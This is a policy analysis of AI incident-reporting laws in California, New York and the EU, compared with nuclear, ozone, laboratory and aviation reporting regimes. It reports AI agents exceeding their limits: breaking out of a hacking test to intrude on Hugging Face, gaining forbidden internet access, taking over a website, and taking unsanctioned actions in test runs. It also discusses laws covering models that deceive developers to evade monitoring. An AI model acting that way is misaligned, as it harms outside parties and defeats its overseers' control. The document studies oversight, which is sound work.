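Chernobyl met all five conditions. Its fallout reached Scandinavia, the source was unmistakable, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring both sides of the Cold War together. Countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation and produced no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

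The ozone treaty took longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and propellants could destroy the ozone layer, but industry held off regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists discovered a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the UN had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing rules. Governments signed the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987.

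A domestic law doesn't require harm that crosses borders. Three Mile Island caused none, yet it led to major reforms of American nuclear regulation. A clear cause matters when officials are responding to damage, as the dispute over COVID-19's origin shows, but SB 53 passed before there was any damage to explain.

Available solutions and aligned interests also apply well here. California had a draft to work from, and the companies' voluntary safety plans were a partial solution already in use. Existing institutions seem less important for passing a law, since a legislature can create the ones it lacks, but they matter for carrying it out. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. That left the new employee little more than three months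 to prepare.

The Option Space calls its five conditions a rough map, not a predictive model. The conditions overlap, and they come from a handful of famous cases, so they can't show how often a crisis met all five and still led to no reform.

### How findings reach federal agencies

In California the evidence reached the governor through experts he had picked. Anyone can also submit evidence to federal agencies, which usually have to invite and consider written comments before they make a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then traced the sources that each comment cited.

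The researchers tested the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material and found evidence against it in the comments. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, while universities cited nearly ten and included about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited more law and government documents, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

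Comments bring new research to officials quickly. About 42 percent of their citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Citing preprints helps when a danger is new, but it leaves officials to judge the work themselves. Many commenters also cited their own organisations, and 38 of them made more than half of these self-citations.

We can't tell from the study whether this evidence changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, in testimony and through the press, so one that submits a thin written comment may still have influence. State legislatures, which passed the only broad laws on frontier developers, don't use this procedure.

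### Whether company support buys weak rules

Critics can argue that a company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. Most of the industry fought a bill that threatened developers with a release ban or large fines, but some of the same companies endorsed a later version that mainly required them to publish plans and follow them. Wiener himself said SB 53 would turn existing voluntary commitments into law. An Anthropic official said much the same about the Illinois bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*.

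The Illinois audits are evidence on the other side, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported a law stricter than California's while much of the technology lobby opposed it. But the auditors check whether a company has followed its own policies, which is one reason the law firm Akerman called the bill "intentionally modest". In return, the companies got a law that stops Illinois cities from writing their own AI rules. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* also reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. Similar state laws are much easier for a developer to comply with than fifty different ones.

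A rule can be strong even when companies support it out of self-interest. DuPont supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals once it had substitutes to sell, and countries have since phased out 98 percent of those chemicals. The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits that governments could tighten later. State AI laws may develop in the same way. Illinois restored the audits ten months after California dropped them, and OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 in August 2026.

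The charge that these laws shut out competitors is weaker, since the revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up from the heaviest duties. Companies that support the laws might still gain an advantage over large rivals with less developed safety programmes, which would have to spend more to comply. That would be a fairly good result for the public, because those rivals' practices most need to change.

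## Whether reporting laws bring hidden failures to light

SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about certain failures, though it sets no safety standard beyond a company's own plan. Ziosi and colleagues see this reporting as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies disclose what they know about the risks and legislators use it to write the next rule.

Whether a reporting law brings hidden failures to light depends on six features: who must report, which failures must be reported, the deadline, who receives the report, whether anyone investigates, and what the public can see. California's 2002 breach notification law required companies to write to the victims, which is how the ChoicePoint fraud became public and prompted laws in other states. The new AI laws require reports to government offices instead.

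### Three AI reporting laws

The table compares AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
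| Threshold | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
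| Investigation | The office reviews the report | The office reviews the report | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None required |

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start once a developer knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay the report until its own investigation is finished.

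The laws also differ in how easily officials can correct them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not to the definition of a reportable incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the law, and under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) it can also write regulations requiring more information after an incident.

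### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

California's emergency services office testified that the intrusion fell below SB 53's threshold, and the definition makes it fairly easy to see why. A "critical safety incident" has to be one of these:

- access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion as in the whistleblower clause
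- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception is arguable. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't have applied. However, breaking out of a test isn't necessarily deception, and OpenAI could have argued that the theft of a limited amount of data didn't make a catastrophe much more likely. The state's reading was reasonable, though the law did not clearly require it.

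Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the concessions made to the bill's opponents, which included limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, did not require actual harm if a model acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted that bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

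New York's legislature used much the same wording in 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have qualified. But the final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Davis Polk, copies California's four categories almost word for word. New York would therefore not have required a report either, even if its law had been in force.

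The original wording might have mattered most in May. If Hochul had signed the bill unchanged in December 2025, it would have taken effect by spring. In late May, OpenAI's internal team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access, which looks like a critical failure of controls. A report could then have reached New York about seven weeks before OpenAI's public announcement. But OpenAI might have argued that the May events did not yet show an increased risk of critical harm, and officials might not have acted on a report.

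In Europe, OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office. The incident doesn't fit neatly into the AI Act's list of serious harms, but it fits much better under the code of practice, which asks for a report within five days when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market.

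Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the report, and sources disagree about which incidents OpenAI reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that the company had filed one about the German website its agents took over in the spring. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) said that it had not. OpenAI had also filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted in May. Euractiv is the more reliable source because a Commission spokesperson confirmed its claim about RubyGems, whereas Hennis was writing for a company that sells compliance training.

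Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the AI Office had later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office asked Anthropic about its models' unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had already announced that incident, so publicity probably prompted the requests at least as much as OpenAI's report did. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The requests score 1 on the outcome scale, and a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, would raise the score to 5.

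*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from developers, hacked companies, independent researchers and government testers. As far as outsiders can tell, no compulsory report was the first to reveal any of them.

### Cyberattacks and laboratory accidents

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that finds such behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone unless the behaviour harms consumers, exposes personal data or affects investors. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A federal bill would require reports of attempts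 to evade human oversight, but it has not become law and scores 1.

CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law of 2022, is broader but has been slow to take effect. It gives companies that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty begins only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes a rule defining who and what the law covers. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and put off the final version until May 2026. Even on that schedule, the duty would begin more than four years after the law passed. It also falls on the victim of an incident, so it would not have required OpenAI to report its own agents.

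American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens have had a much stricter duty for two decades. They must notify federal regulators immediately if they lose a pathogen or if one escapes the equipment meant to contain it, and they must send a full report within seven days. The duty applies even if nobody falls ill. A laboratory must report an exposure if a worker tears a glove and may have touched the pathogen, for example, so this is largely a system for reporting near misses.

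Requiring laboratories to report incidents with dangerous pathogens produces many reports. CDC staff counted 727 possible thefts, losses and releases from 2004 to 2010, or about 104 a year, including 11 laboratory infections. USA Today found more than 1,100 incidents from 2008 to 2012, or over 220 a year, in a count that also covered animal and plant diseases. In the late 2010s there were around 200 releases in a typical year. More laboratories were working with these pathogens, and Texas A&M's $1 million penalty in 2008 had shown the others that they could be fined for failing to report, so the rise need not mean that laboratories became more careless.

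These reports seem to have changed few rules. The regulators publish yearly totals but keep the names of laboratories confidential. By contrast, in 2014 the government announced three lapses at named laboratories, and these helped bring about a funding pause. Officials had received more than a thousand confidential reports before those lapses without stopping any line of research, though most of the reports described minor accidents.

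### Reporting near misses

GovAI makes seven recommendations to states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent to the company responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
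6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the industry.

The first two matter most because together they would have covered OpenAI's warning signs in May. Tracing agents would have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know for days whose model had attacked it. The third would have gone further than the investigation OpenAI allowed, which did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked.

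California and the EU mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, even when a developer can see the danger but not the outcome. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps a user with a biological weapon. The developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn what the user did next. The paper proposes requiring an immediate report in such cases, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

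They also want regulators to group related incidents. European financial firms already have to count technical failures with the same root cause together, so several small ones can jointly cross the threshold. Under such a rule, the incidents at the German website, RubyGems and Hugging Face might have looked like one serious problem, since all three involved OpenAI's agents acting on outside systems within a few months.

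Some hidden harms never produce an incident to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users, roughly half a million people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency, but almost none of their conversations would cross a legal threshold individually. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies measure the usual rate of such signs and raise an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This approach is promising for harms that are delayed or visible only in aggregate, but companies would first have to agree on what to count, and a rate that had always been too high would not set off the alarm.

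Gomez and colleagues tested their proposed criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation and two for a lesser alert, but three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot that the researchers classed as a near miss. A law that covers near misses therefore still has to define them well enough to include such cases.

### Too many reports, and the fear of confessing

Near misses may be very common. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). At that rate, a developer that ran 500 similar test runs a year would have about 950 events to report. A small office might struggle to review that many reports, and New York's AI office had one full-time employee in September.

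CISA faced a similar worry on a larger scale. It expected its proposed rule to bring in about 25,000 reports a year, and businesses complained that the rule covered too many companies and incidents.

Near-miss reporting should probably have two levels. A developer would log every near miss but report only those that recur or reveal a weakness other companies might share. The EU code already has the lower level. Hennis points out that it requires companies to consider near misses when they reassess their safety plans, but not to report them to the AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which also counts near misses as incidents, draws on nine reporting systems in other industries and considers how compulsory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

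The risk of self-incrimination is harder to deal with. California's emergency services office may pass a developer's report to other state agencies, and the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking its own safety plan. So lawyers will advise companies to read the reporting threshold narrowly. Euractiv suspects OpenAI of doing this in Europe, because OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents. The EU code says that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this doesn't stop regulators from using the facts in the report.

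American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents, offers weaker protection. It only stops regulators from punishing a company using information obtained solely from its report.

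Such protection could let a developer escape a deserved penalty by quickly reporting a reckless decision. The aviation waiver excludes deliberate violations and accidents, and an AI waiver would need similar exceptions. The AI waiver would also be harder to apply, because a pilot who misreads an altimeter has plainly made a mistake, while a company that runs a test with weak safeguards has usually decided to take the risk.

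### Reports that only officials see

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe an unrepaired security flaw, and companies will be more candid if competitors and journalists can't read it.

The yearly summaries will give the public little information. New York's first one is due in 2028 and must be anonymised and aggregated. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a summary of one or two incidents can hardly be useful without revealing which company was responsible. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the public will be able to submit reports in New York, as in California, which could help researchers like those who discovered the RubyGems case. But those researchers won't be able to read what the company submitted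 about the same event.

A report that only officials see can still trigger action. Officials responded to Claude Mythos and to the December encryption discoveries without public anger, though in both cases the companies or the government also made a public announcement. But officials' knowledge is clearly not always enough. TSA did not act after the 2020 attack on a gas facility, and Senator Wyden could not change the phone records programme before Snowden's leak.

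Secret reports are therefore likely to work best when the official who reads them already has the authority to act and some reason to use it. They are a poor way to prompt a new statute, because most of the legislators who would vote on it haven't seen the evidence. California lets its officials send incident reports to the legislature but doesn't require them to. A better compromise would be to publish the company's name and the type of failure within weeks, and withhold technical details until the company has fixed the flaw.

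### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors who work inside a company don't have to wait for an incident to cross a legal threshold. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

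OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's assessors have less power than bank examiners. A bank can't refuse its examiners, who work for the government and can order it to change what it does. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to change anything. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally secret. The public may therefore learn more from METR's assessors than from the incident reports that state law requires.

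The agreed scope of an assessment can still exclude the most important evidence. The arrangements are also voluntary, so they score 2, and they cover only two developers. If an assessor found a serious danger and the company then redacted the findings, SB 53's whistleblower clause would not protect the assessor for taking them to the attorney general.
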